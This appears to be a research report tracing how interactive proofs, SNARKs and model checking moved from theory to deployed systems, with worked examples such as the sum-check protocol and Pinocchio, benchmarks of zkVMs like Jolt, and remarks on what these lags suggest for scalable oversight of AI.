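# How long verification theory took to reach deployed systems, and what that suggests for AI oversight

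## What verification theory promises and how a lag is dated

Two branches of theoretical computer science deal with checking work that the checker could not redo. Model checking, which dates from 1981, tests the design of a chip or a program against a stated requirement. The theory of proof systems, which took shape between 1985 and 1992, concerns computations run on someone else's machine. Engineers use both today, though neither was very practical when its founding papers appeared. Researchers have proposed methods of the same family for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Nobody knows when those methods will be ready, but the time the earlier theories took to become practical bears on the question.

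In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) wrote that with their proof system "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers", even if the supercomputers run unreliable software on untested hardware. They divided the work between a Solver, which did not have to be trusted, and a Checker, a device small enough for engineers to examine thoroughly once and then use for every problem. One of their examples was the classification of the finite simple groups, the "Enormous Theorem", which ran to an estimated 15,000 pages. They doubted that any one person had been able to check all of it. A harder case was a tape said to hold the output of a huge computation, because running the computation again would repeat any systematic error in the machine.

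People who rent computing power later faced the same difficulty. In their 2015 survey, *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, Walfish and Blumberg reviewed the usual remedies. A customer can run the job on several machines and compare the results, but this fails if all the machines share a fault. Spot checks on a sample of results will miss rare errors. If the machine returns a proof with its answer, the customer needs to make few assumptions about what might go wrong.

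Supervising a capable AI system raises a similar problem, which researchers call scalable oversight. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines it as the problem of supervising training accurately when the tasks are too complex for people to understand and verify directly. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a language model that learns to decide, from hundreds of pages of company records, which laws the company has broken. An expert could read all the records, but that is a lot of work for one training example. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use a long legal contract as a similar example in *How to Avoid Debate*, where the AI makes the claim and a human, the weaker party, checks it. The problem continues after training, when the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer (*Human-LLM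 Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

### The methods in plain words

In all the proof systems, a prover supplies evidence for a claim and a weaker verifier checks it. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, started from the difference between a proof "written down in a book" and one "explained in class", where the listener can interrupt. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks random questions and the prover answers them. Walfish and Blumberg compare this to a lawyer questioning a witness, where each answer limits what the witness can say next until a liar has no consistent answer left. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one except with a small, bounded probability. The verifier relies on the randomness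 of its own coin tosses and does not need to trust the prover.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Quisquater, Guillou and Berson's *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children* illustrates this with a cave whose two passages are joined at the far end by a secret door. A man who claims to know the magic words that open the door enters one passage unseen. A reporter then walks to the fork, flips a coin to choose a passage, and calls for him to return by it. Without the words, he would succeed half the time, and his chance of succeeding forty times in a row would be about one in a trillion. After forty successes, the reporter believes him without having heard the words. The reporter cannot convince others by showing them a film of the tests, because a rival could film an impostor and cut out the failures. The same kind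 of proof lets a person show that she knows a password without revealing it.

Quanta Magazine's *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof* explains the probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, with a restaurant bill for a million diners. Checking the total ordinarily means adding up every line. Two 1992 papers showed that a bill of any length can be rewritten so that a few random checks will expose a wrong total with high probability. The prover has to do the rewriting, which turned out to take the most computation.

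An argument, in the technical sense, is a proof with a weaker guarantee. As Thaler (2022) explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, an argument system allows convincing "proofs" of false statements to exist, as long as finding one takes an impractical amount of computing power. Similarly, opening a lock with a thirty-digit combination is convincing evidence that someone knows the number, although a fast enough machine could open it by trying every number. The soundness of an argument system depends on beliefs about which problems are hard, and such beliefs can change. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow, who co-wrote the 1991 paper with Babai, reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October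 2026). Guan and colleagues cite such results as a reason for caution about cryptographic assumptions. They also cite a faster attack on a problem underlying elliptic-curve cryptography; the derivation of that attack assumes those results.

SNARK stands for succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. The proof is short, consists of a single message, and shows that the prover has the data in question, not just that such data exist. For example, a taxpayer with a box of signed receipts could send the tax office one short message showing that she holds receipts adding up to the sum she claims. Any official could check the message years later without contacting her or opening the box. If the message also keeps the receipts private, it is a zero-knowledge SNARK.

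Model checking tests a description of a system against a requirement, without questioning a prover. For example, an engineer describes the controller for the traffic lights at a crossroads as a set of states and the possible steps between them, and writes down the requirement that the two roads never have a green light at the same time. A program then examines every state the controller can reach and either confirms that the requirement holds or prints a counterexample, the sequence of steps that ends with both lights green. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) report that some people use the technique for the counterexamples alone. The main obstacle is state explosion, the exponential growth in the number of states as engineers add components.

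### Checking an execution, a design or an answer

Suppose a firm hires an outside company to run its payroll program. A proof system can establish that the company's machine ran that program on this month's hours and produced these wages. If the program contains the wrong overtime rule, the wages will be wrong even though the proof is valid. Model checking and related methods address the rule by comparing the design with a written requirement, but they don't establish that a particular machine ran the program faithfully on a particular night. Neither method can settle whether the wages are fair, because nobody has written down what fairness requires in a form that a machine could check.

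Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, describe verifiable computation and program verification as complementary problems, because verifiable computation takes the program as given and checks only whether the prover's execution agrees with it. Babai and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 1991. Their Checker confirms the computation only as the user specified it, which they called part of the "conceptual price" of such a fast checker.

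Much of AI oversight involves judging the answer itself. A contract, for example, is judged by what a competent lawyer would think of each passage, because no specification exists for a good one. Chen and colleagues represent that judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that a computation can consult but whose inner workings the protocol cannot use. The classical results on interactive proofs do not carry over directly, because they assume a computation with a complete mathematical description. Guan and colleagues add that off-the-shelf versions of the proof systems now in practical use cannot handle oracles either. One proposed way around this is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Such a protocol can reduce the number of human judgements needed, but it still relies on most of them being sound, whereas a SNARK for a payroll program has no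 such requirement. The history of proof systems is therefore evidence about a problem that is related to AI oversight but probably easier.

### Five dates

A technique comes into use in stages, so a lag means little unless we specify which two events it runs between. Five dates cover most of the path from a founding result to ordinary professional practice. The table lists them for proof systems, along with the time between each date and October 2016, when the cryptocurrency Zcash launched using SNARKs.

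| Date | What has to have happened | Proof systems | Years to Zcash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theorem | Researchers publish the founding result | 1985 (interactive proofs) or 1992 (PCP theorem) | 31 or 24 |
| Affordable design | Researchers publish a version whose cost looks bearable on paper | 2007–2008 | 8 or 9 |
| Prototype | Working code runs real examples at a measured cost | 2013 (Pinocchio) | 3 |
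| Production use | People outside the research group rely on the system | 2016 (Zcash) | 0 |
| Routine use | Ordinary professionals use it as a normal part of the job | No agreed year | – |

So the same event came 31 years after the idea and three years after a prototype, and both counts are correct. The long count includes the years when nobody knew how to make the prover's work feasible. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum helped end that period in 2008 with an interactive proof whose honest prover runs in feasible time. The short count covers only the engineering and the search for a user. Which lag applies to another field depends on which of the five dates that field has reached. It would be a mistake to apply the three-year figure to a protocol that exists only as a theorem, or the 31-year figure to one that already runs.

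Even the first date is open to dispute. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2011) wrote that the existence of succinct non-interactive arguments had been "an intriguing question for the past two decades". They knew of two candidates, one in an idealised model and one that rested on an elaborate assumption. A history of SNARKs in particular could reasonably start in 2011, which would make the lag to Zcash five years.

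The end date of the lag also depends on what counts as production use. Thaler notes that practical zero-knowledge proofs for a few highly specialised statements have existed for decades, and that only general-purpose ones, which work for arbitrary computations, are recent. If the specialised proofs count, most of the long lag disappears.

Routine use is the hardest of the five to date, and a range of years is more accurate than a single year. In a preface dated August 2020, almost four years after the launch of Zcash, Thaler was still asking whether the next five to ten years would make general-purpose arguments efficient enough for "routine deployment". Woodcock and colleagues surveyed 128 papers in 2022, and their initial impression was that the available systems suited only special-purpose applications. For model checking, two experts described the same industry differently in the same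 issue of a journal. In his introduction to the 2009 lecture, the editor Moshe Vardi wrote that many major hardware and software companies "are beginning to use" the technique. A few pages later, Emerson wrote that verification by model checking "is now done routinely on a widespread basis".

### What the evidence can establish

Theorems have exact dates and settle what is possible in principle, but they are a poor guide to how much time and storage a computation would take in practice. According to Quanta Magazine, a prover using the PCPs of the 1990s would have needed thousands of years for any practical computation, and a hard drive the size of a planet to store the result.

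Benchmarks measure a system's overhead, but the result depends on the task and baseline the experimenter chooses. Walfish and Blumberg compared systems on the multiplication of two 128-by-128 grids of numbers. Running the multiplication locally took 3.5 milliseconds with ordinary arithmetic and 103 milliseconds with a library that keeps full precision. Checking a proof took longer than 3.5 milliseconds in every system, but several systems took less than 103 milliseconds, excluding setup time. Walfish and Blumberg remarked that published claims to beat local execution rested on "very expensive baselines". They also called the systems of 2015 "basically toys", but Zcash launched the following year. Thaler explains that blockchains created a demand for proofs of fairly simple statements, which existing systems could manage despite their overhead. A benchmark on general computation may therefore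 not show when one narrow use becomes worthwhile.

A deployment record gives the date when someone began to rely on a system, but it does not show that the system was sound. Flaws found later in live systems are better evidence about soundness. A serious flaw means that production use began before the promised guarantee held in practice. The absence of known flaws is weaker evidence, since it may only mean that few people have looked.

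Outsiders often have only companies' own reports of the work done inside them, especially in chip design. Firms choose what to publish and have little reason to describe a method they tried and dropped. They may also publish years after first using a method, so a report gives only the latest possible date for first use. Surveys come closest to measuring routine use, provided that the respondents resemble the profession as a whole and all understand "use" the same way.

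Historical studies of how research reaches practice are biased when they start from techniques that succeeded and trace them backwards. A technique that never reached practice has no lag to measure, so the average leaves it out. Proof systems and model checking both reached practice, so their histories can suggest how long adoption takes when it happens, but not how often it happens.

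## Why the early proof systems could not be run

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined interactive proofs in 1985, and László Babai proposed a closely related system the same year. Both definitions limit the verifier to a feasible amount of computation but put no limit on the prover. This suited a theory about which claims a weak verifier could be convinced of, but it also meant that a protocol could meet the definition even if an honest prover would need longer than the age of the universe to run it.

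For some narrow claims, the prover's work was small from the start. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir built an identification scheme in which a person proves that she knows a secret square root in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They also found a way to remove the back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The prover generates the verifier's challenges herself by applying a hash function, which scrambles data into a short unpredictable string, to her own opening message. She cannot control the challenges, because any change to the message changes the hash. In a history of ten milestone papers, the security firm zkSecurity calls this work the first practical application of zero-knowledge proofs.

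Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in 1986 that any claim with a checkable written proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. Their method translates the claim into a puzzle about colouring a network with three colours so that no two neighbours match. The prover locks away the colour of every node, the verifier picks two neighbours, and the prover unlocks just those two. Then the prover shuffles the colours and they repeat the process. If a network has a million links and a cheating prover has broken the rule at only one, the verifier has a one in a million chance of finding it in each round, so it needs several million rounds to be confident. The method keeps the prover's data secret but doesn't reduce the verifier's work.

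### The sum-check protocol by hand

In 1990 Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, followed by Shamir, proved that interactive proofs cover every problem a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes. The result, written IP = PSPACE, surprised the field. Thaler, in the lecture slides *Verifiable Computing*, recalls that researchers had thought interactive proofs were only slightly more powerful than ordinary written ones. The main tool was the sum-check protocol, which many systems still use. It lets a verifier check a sum with an enormous number of terms while evaluating the summed formula only once, at a random point.

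A small case shows how it works. Take the formula g(x, y) = x + 2xy and do all arithmetic modulo 97, so that only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. The prover claims that the values of g at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 4. (The values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the claim is true.)

1. The prover leaves x open, adds up over y, and sends the result, s₁(X) = 4X. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 0 + 4 = 4, as claimed.
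2. The verifier picks a random number between 0 and 96, say 10, and calculates s₁(10) = 40. The prover now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 40.
3. The prover sends s₂(Y) = 10 + 20Y, which is g with x set to 10. The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 10 + 30 = 40.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, and calculates s₂(5) = 110, which is 13 modulo 97. It then works out g(10, 5) = 10 + 100 = 110 for itself, again gets 13, and accepts.

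Suppose instead that the prover claims a total of 7. The honest message 4X would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different line, such as 7X. Two different lines meet at one point at most, and these two meet only at 0. Unless the verifier picks 0, the prover must then defend another false value. If the verifier picks 10, for example, the false line gives 70, but the true value is 40. The prover might continue with 10 + 50Y, which passes the next check because 10 + 60 = 70. At Y = 5 it gives 260, or 66 modulo 97, but the verifier's own calculation gives 13, so the verifier rejects the claim. In each of the two rounds, at most one of the verifier's 97 possible picks lets the prover escape detection, so a false claim survives with probability at most 2/97, or about 2%.

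In general, the bound is the number of variables times the highest power to which any of them appears, divided by the size of the field (the set of numbers in use, here the 97 remainders). A sum over 40 variables, each at most squared, would have a bound of 80/97, which is too high to be useful. Replacing 97 with a 128-bit prime lowers the bound to less than one in 10³⁶. Longer numbers slow each multiplication somewhat, but every extra digit cuts the bound on the chance of error tenfold. Vu, Setty and colleagues (2013) derive a bound of the same form for a whole computation in *A hybrid architecture for interactive verifiable computation*, then neglect it because their field is so large.

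A sum over 40 variables has more than a trillion terms. The verifier needs only 40 short rounds and one evaluation of the formula, but the prover has to add up all the terms to compute its messages. The 1990 protocols required far more work from the prover, too much for faster computers or better programming to make them practical. Thaler notes that even for very simple problems the honest prover would need superpolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

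### From a program to polynomials

People usually want to check that a program gave the correct output for a given input. In the method that Walfish and Blumberg describe, a compiler first unrolls the program into a circuit, a network of simple gates joined by wires. A circuit has no loops, so a loop that runs a thousand times becomes a thousand copies of the same gates. The prover runs the circuit and records the value on every wire in a transcript. If the output is wrong, no valid transcript exists.

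Each gate then becomes an equation. If an AND gate takes inputs z₁ and z₂ and outputs z₃, each 0 or 1, it works correctly exactly when z₃ − z₁z₂ = 0. For an OR gate the condition is z₃ − z₁ − z₂ + z₁z₂ = 0. Later systems mostly use arithmetic circuits, whose wires carry whole numbers and whose gates add and multiply.

The last step combines all the equations into one. The neatest way of doing this dates from 2012, when Gennaro, Gentry and colleagues published *Quadratic Span Programs and Succinct NIZKs without PCPs*. Consider a circuit with inputs 1, 1, 3 and 4. Gate 1 multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12. Gate 2 adds the two 1s and multiplies the result by 12 to get 24. Now choose three polynomials that record the gates' left inputs, right inputs and outputs at X = 1 and X = 2:

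- L(X) = 4 − X, which gives the left inputs 3 and 2.
- R(X) = 8X − 4, which gives the right inputs 4 and 12.
- O(X) = 12X, which gives the outputs 12 and 24.

If both gates multiplied correctly, P = L·R − O is zero at X = 1 and X = 2, which means (X − 1)(X − 2) divides P. Here P = −8(X − 1)(X − 2), so it does. If the prover claims an output of 25, O becomes 13X − 1 and P is −1 at X = 2, so (X − 1)(X − 2) no longer divides P. The test is the same for a million multiplication gates, with a million factors in the divisor.

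Using polynomials makes small errors easy to find. If one gate in a million is wrong, a verifier who inspects a hundred gates at random will almost certainly miss it. But two different polynomials of degree two million can agree at no more than two million points, and a large field has far more points than that. One wrong gate therefore makes the equation fail at almost every point, so a test at a single random point will almost certainly expose it.

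Converting a program into a circuit can itself add work. Thaler roughly estimates that the circuit has between one and 10,000 times as many gates as the original program has steps. Matrix multiplication adds almost no extra gates. Programs full of comparisons and branches add many, and so does ordinary multiplication when the circuit has to work on single bits.

### More bits than atoms

After refinements of the 1992 PCP theorem, the verifier had to read only three bits. The difficulty was the size of the encoding.

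The simplest encoding, which Walfish and Blumberg work through, consists of two tables. For a transcript of n bits, one table records whether each possible selection of those bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The other does the same for every selection of pairs of bits, with each pair multiplied together. The verifier can evaluate the circuit's polynomial at a random point with one look-up in each table, and can test whether the tables have the right form with a few more. But the larger table has 2 to the power n² entries. For a circuit with 17 wires that is about 10⁸⁷, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and useful programs need circuits with millions of wires.

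The full PCP theorem avoids tables of exponential size by nesting one encoding inside another, so that the proof's length grows only as a power of the computation's length. The powers and constant factors were still far too large for practical use. Walfish and Blumberg estimate that the resulting proofs would have needed more storage bits than the universe has atoms. In *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations* (2011), Setty, Blumberg and Walfish describe an early design of their own for multiplying two m-by-m grids. The prover's work grew as m⁹, with a constant factor above 10¹⁶. Multiplying two 100-by-100 grids directly takes about a million multiplications, but the prover would have needed at least 10³⁴ operations. At a billion operations a second, that would take some 300 quadrillion years.

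They gave two other reasons why PCPs were impractical. The constructions that shortened the proofs were so intricate that nobody was likely to program them without mistakes, and even a small mistake can destroy security. The theory also described computations as circuits operating on single bits, which are far longer than the programs they represent. *Short PCPs Verifiable in Polylogarithmic Time* (Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues, 2006) reduced the encoded proof to slightly more than the length of an ordinary one, ignoring constant factors, as theorists do.

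Joe Kilian had already removed one obstacle in 1992 by letting the prover keep the proof instead of sending it all to the verifier. In his protocol, the prover hashes the entries of the PCP in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single short string is left, which it sends to the verifier. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the string at its root commits the prover to every entry. The verifier then chooses which entries to check, and the prover reveals them along with the hashes that connect them to the root. For a proof with a trillion entries, each revealed entry requires about 40 hashes. Silvio Micali combined this with Fiat and Shamir's technique, using a hash function to choose the entries so that the verifier no longer had to send any messages. zkSecurity suggests that Micali's construction, whose journal version appeared in 2000, could count as the first SNARK,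 although the name came later.

Kilian and Micali had made the verifier's side cheap. The prover still had to build the whole PCP, and then hash it as well.

### Three ways of questioning the prover

By the mid-2000s, the remaining task was to find a protocol in which nobody had to write out the encoded transcript. Without a full encoding, the verifier cannot simply ask the prover for a few entries, because a prover that sees the questions before settling on an encoding can invent answers that fit. Walfish and Blumberg distinguish three ways around this problem.

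One approach uses interaction between the prover and the verifier. In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed a protocol that works through the circuit a layer at a time. The prover starts with a claim about the output. Each run of sum-check reduces the current claim to one about the layer below, until the last claim is about the input, which the verifier already has. If the original claim was false, then with high probability every later claim is false too, and the verifier finds the error when it checks the last one. The method needs no cryptography, so it is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover's work finally grew as a fixed power of the circuit's size, though by Thaler's account it was roughly the fourth power. In 2012 Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler changed the polynomials that represent the circuit so that most of the terms in the prover's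 messages cancelled out. This made the prover's work almost proportional to the circuit's size, but only for circuits made of similar blocks running in parallel.

Another approach is to make the prover commit to its proof without writing it out. In 2007 Ishai, Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky returned to the exponentially long tables, each of which is a linear function. Relatively few coefficients determine every entry, so a prover who has the transcript can calculate entries on request instead of storing the table. To commit the prover to one function, the verifier first makes it evaluate the function at hidden points, then checks that later answers agree with those values. This simple encoding was also much easier to program than the short ones, but the prover's work still grew as the square of the circuit's size.

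Setty and colleagues then reduced that work in several steps. For matrix multiplication, replacing circuits that operate on bits with circuits that operate on numbers cut the number of wires by a factor of 10,000 and the prover's work by a factor of 100 million. Splitting the task into parts and checking them in a batch reduced the work by another factor of about 100. A less computationally demanding way to hide the verifier's questions replaced most of the encryption. The prover still had to do about 12m times the work of multiplying two m-by-m matrices directly, or 1,200 times for 100-by-100 matrices. The verifier also had to do so much setup for each program that checking a proof saved work only over many runs.

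The remaining way is to hide the questions. The verifier encrypts its questions in advance, and the prover calculates answers from the encrypted form without learning which entries they concern. Because the questions stay secret, they can be reused for any number of proofs. Jens Groth had built a related argument in 2010 whose proofs consisted of 42 group elements (numbers of a special cryptographic kind), whatever the size of the circuit, but the prover's work grew with the square of that size. Gennaro and colleagues reduced the proof to seven elements and made the prover's work grow only slightly faster than the circuit. The security of both schemes depends on a "knowledge" assumption, that anyone who produces a certain kind of output must know how it was produced. Cryptographers call such assumptions non-falsifiable, because there is no well-defined challenge that an attacker could win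 to refute them. Earlier results suggest that SNARKs need a non-falsifiable assumption.

The table shows how the prover's work grew with S, the number of gates.

| Protocol | Year | Growth of the prover's work | Steps for a million gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishai, Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky | 2007 | S² | 10¹² |
| Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum | 2008 | S⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Groth | 2010 | S² | 10¹² |
| Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler | 2012 | S log S | 2 × 10⁷ |
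| Gennaro and colleagues | 2012 | S log² S | 4 × 10⁸ |

The figures leave out constant factors, and some steps take longer than others. A cryptographic operation takes about a thousand times as long as a field multiplication, which favours the two protocols that use no cryptography. Even so, at a billion steps a second, 10²⁴ steps would take about 30 million years, and 4 × 10⁸ steps would take less than a second.

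### Pinocchio

*Pinocchio* (Parno, Howell and colleagues, 2013) turned the encoding of Gennaro and colleagues into a working system. A programmer writes in a restricted form of C. A compiler unrolls the loops, copies each function into wherever the program calls it, and produces an arithmetic circuit over a field of 254-bit numbers. Additions take almost no work in this encoding. Comparisons take much more, because the circuit has to split a number into bits and prove that each bit a satisfies a(1 − a) = 0. The compiler also has to know in advance which position in an array each step will read, which rules out many ordinary programs.

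Before the first proof, someone chooses a secret point s and publishes a key containing disguised values of the circuit's polynomials at s. Disguised values can be added, so the prover can combine them into disguised versions of L(s), R(s) and O(s) without learning s. The prover also divides P by the required factors and supplies the disguised value of the quotient H at s. The verifier then uses a pairing, an operation that can multiply two disguised numbers once, to check that L·R − O equals H times the divisor at s.

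In the two-gate example, H is −8. If s were 10, L would be −6, R would be 76 and O would be 120. The left side would be −456 − 120 = −576, and the right side would be −8 × 9 × 8 = −576. A prover who claimed an output of 25 would have no polynomial H that worked, and would not know s, the point at which a fake one would have to pass. Other elements of the proof force the prover to use the same wire values in L, R and O.

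The whole proof is eight group elements, or 288 bytes, however long the program ran. Anyone with the small public verification key can check it. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover adds random multiples of the divisor to L, R and O, which hides the wire values without affecting divisibility. The main weakness of the design is that anyone who knows the secret point s can forge proofs, so whoever generates the key has to destroy s.

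The original scheme needed an extra step to guarantee consistent wire values, and this step more than tripled the size of the polynomials. Parno and colleagues moved the guarantee into the proof itself, which cut the work of generating a proof to about a third.

### Missing theory or too few builders

Part of the delay was certainly due to a lack of theory, since before 2008 nobody had a general interactive proof with a feasible honest prover. PCPs had a less obvious defect. *On the Concrete Efficiency of Probabilistically-Checkable Proofs* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2012) examines how long a computation must be before using a PCP takes less work than running the computation again. For most of the published constructions, no computation is long enough. Theorists had built them to prove that certain problems are hard even to solve approximately, and for that purpose it did not matter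 if the verifier worked as long as the original program. For a central component of one of the better systems, published by Ben-Sasson and Sudan in 2005, the threshold was a computation of size 2⁶⁸³, a number with 206 digits. The 2012 paper reduced it to 2⁴³, about nine trillion.

Faster computers explain little of the change. If speeds doubled every two years between the PCP theorem in 1992 and Pinocchio in 2013, hardware accounts for a speedup of about 1,400 times. Walfish and Blumberg report that trillionfold improvements over the naive protocols were not unusual.

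There is also good evidence that the early proof systems were neglected. Parno and colleagues write that researchers considered general-purpose proof systems so impractical that "no one bothered to implement" them. Vu and colleagues likewise found that builders had given the protocols little attention, assuming that performance would be hopeless. Setty and colleagues called the impracticality of PCPs "folklore", though they thought the scepticism well-founded. They joked that after their own improvements they no longer worried about "being laughed out of the room". All three groups went on to build such systems, so they had some reason to stress how little came before them.

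At least one person had tried earlier. Bhattacharyya, in *Implementing Probabilistically Checkable Proofs of Proximity*, programmed a prover and verifier for that same component of Ben-Sasson and Sudan's system at MIT, funded by a grant supplement for undergraduate research. He found that the constants governing the length of the proof were "not at all large". This is compatible with a break-even size of 2⁶⁸³, because even a short proof can need an enormous number of checks before the known theorems guarantee that it is sound. His program tested whether a table of numbers came from a polynomial, and did not verify the execution of any program. The attempt weakens the claim that nobody tried, but it suggests that anyone willing to build such a system in the mid-2000s would soon have needed theory that did not yet exist.

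The two explanations overlap, because what theorists find depends partly on what they look for. Ishai, Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky took their encoding from the 1992 work on the PCP theorem, and the later systems based on their commitment used an encryption scheme that Taher ElGamal had published in 1985. The main components had been available for about 15 years before anyone combined them for this purpose. Setty and colleagues describe their switch from bits to numbers, which saved more work than any other step, as unsurprising in theory and critical in practice. This line of research could probably have started in the 1990s if more people had wanted to run the protocols. The same is not true of Pinocchio, because it depends on pairings, which cryptographers began to build with only around 2000.

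After 2007 the delays were much shorter. Four years passed between Ishai, Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky's design and the prototype by Setty and colleagues, and four years also passed between Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol and the version by Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler. Gennaro and colleagues posted their encoding in 2012, and Pinocchio followed in 2013. Three of Pinocchio's four authors had also worked on the encoding.

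## What producing a proof has cost, from 2012 to 2026

Prover overhead is the work of running a program and proving the result, divided by the work of only running it. With an overhead of 1,000, a job that normally takes one second would take nearly 17 minutes to run and prove on the same machine. Published figures depend on the task, the baseline, and whether the experimenter counted work or waiting time. Running the prover on many machines at once shortens the wait without reducing the total work.

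By 2015, enough prototypes existed for Walfish and Blumberg to compare eight systems published between 2012 and 2014, including Pinocchio. They used versions that members of their research group had re-implemented. The prover and verifier each had a 2.7 GHz Intel Xeon machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. One task was multiplying two 128-by-128 matrices, which takes 3.5 milliseconds without a proof. Producing a proof generally took several orders of magnitude longer. At 100,000 times longer, for example, the task would take almost six minutes.

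Thaler refined the 2012 protocol he had developed with Cormode and Mitzenmacher, and achieved a far lower overhead, between 10 and 100 depending on the baseline. The full-precision baseline of 103 milliseconds is 29 times as long as the ordinary one, so the choice of baseline alone can change the overhead by more than a factor of ten. Thaler's method still worked only for circuits with a regular, repeating structure, and the 2012 protocol could not test which of two numbers was larger.

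TinyRAM was the most general of the eight systems. Its circuits reproduced the steps of a simple processor, so it could handle any C program, but they were orders of magnitude larger than Pinocchio's for the same program. The grid multiplication was too long for TinyRAM to run, so Walfish and Blumberg estimated its performance by extrapolation. They estimated that the verifier's setup would take about nine months of processor time, and that checking proofs would save work only after 265 million multiplications. Pinocchio's break-even point was in the thousands.

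### General-purpose provers

Later developers took up TinyRAM's approach in systems called zkVMs, which prove that ordinary compiled programs ran correctly. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) describes the usual workflow. A programmer writes a program in an ordinary language, almost always Rust, and compiles it with an ordinary compiler. The zkVM runs the compiled program, records every instruction and memory access, and turns the record into a proof. This removes the need to design a circuit for each program, but the prover has to account for every instruction.

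Arun, Setty and Thaler described a zkVM called Jolt in *Jolt*, presented at the Eurocrypt conference in 2024. a16z crypto, part of a venture capital firm that invests in this field, built the working version. *Building Jolt*, by Zhu and Ragsdale, puts the overhead of earlier zkVMs at a factor of about 100 million, and that of Jolt's first release at under one million. Their benchmark was a chain of hashes, each the input to the next, on a machine with 64 processor cores and no graphics cards. Jolt was over five times as fast as the zkVM RISC Zero and up to twice as fast as SP1, another zkVM.

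If RISC Zero and SP1 had an overhead of 100 million, a prover with an overhead below one million should have beaten them by a factor of more than a hundred. The actual improvement over the best rivals of the time was much smaller, so the 100 million figure presumably describes older systems or a different way of counting.

*Jolt gets a 6× speedup*, from a16z crypto, reports an overhead of just under 100,000 for a later release, compared with about one million for other projects. The release could prove over a million processor cycles a second on 32 cores. If each core runs at 3 GHz, the 32 cores run 96 billion cycles a second, or about 96,000 for each cycle they prove, which is consistent with the reported overhead. The baseline is RISC-V, a simple instruction set. The overhead would be higher against well-optimised native code, because a modern processor often completes several instructions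 in one cycle.

A benchmark from Starknet partly checks the comparison, since Starknet promotes a rival prover called S-two and had no reason to favour Jolt. Its *Overview of zkVM and Proof Systems* (2025) reports tests from July 2025 that calculated Fibonacci numbers on an AMD machine with 48 processor threads and no graphics cards. With 65,536 steps, S-two took 2.2 times as long as Jolt, SP1 3.5 times, RISC Zero 5.6 times and a zkVM called OpenVM 8.2 times. With twice as many steps, S-two took 1.4 times as long as Jolt and SP1 2.7 times.

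Jolt was the fastest in both tests, but its lead was less than tenfold and partly reflected work the other systems do regardless of program length. SP1, RISC Zero and OpenVM also did extra work to combine their proofs into one. On the other hand, the test may have used an older version of Jolt than the one with an overhead below 100,000. The test program, a loop that adds two numbers, is also simple, and the ranking could differ on a realistic program.

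A 100,000-fold overhead still rules out most uses. One second of computation would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to prove on the same hardware. At one million it would take eleven and a half days, and at 100 million just over three years. If the original program used one core and the prover split its work perfectly across 32, the 28 hours would fall to 52 minutes, but the total work would stay the same. Zhu and Ragsdale wrote that the first release of Jolt, on a fast laptop, proved programs only as fast as a 100 kHz processor could run them, which is about 150 times slower than a graphing calculator.

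### Protocols, engineering and hardware

Faster processors do little to reduce overhead, because they speed up the ordinary run as well. The clearest gains came from changes to the protocols. a16z crypto attributes Jolt's sixfold speedup to Twist and Shout, a new method of proving that each read from memory returned the value last written there. Some of the prover's work in this method is the same however long the program runs, so the work per instruction falls in longer runs. The prover ended up doing fewer than 800 field multiplications per instruction.

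Nexus, another zkVM developer, reported a speedup of about 1,000 times over its own earlier versions after it replaced the underlying proof system. Nexus also changed how programs run inside the zkVM, so the new proof system may not account for all of the gain, and a company's old product is an easy baseline to beat.

Much of the engineering effort has gone into precompiles, hand-built circuits for operations that many programs repeat, such as hashing. They trade some of a zkVM's generality for speed. In *Introducing SP1 Reth*, Succinct, which develops SP1, credits precompiles with cutting the cost of proving a block of Ethereum transactions tenfold. Earlier general-purpose provers needed $10 to $20 of computing per block. Even with precompiles, SP1 cost five to six times as much as a rival's custom circuits, which cost 20 to 50 cents per block. Zhu and Ragsdale turned precompiles off in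 their benchmark to compare the core provers. But deployed zkVMs use precompiles heavily, as a16z crypto acknowledges in its *FAQ on Jolt’s initial implementation*, so benchmarks without them overstate the cost of the programs customers run.

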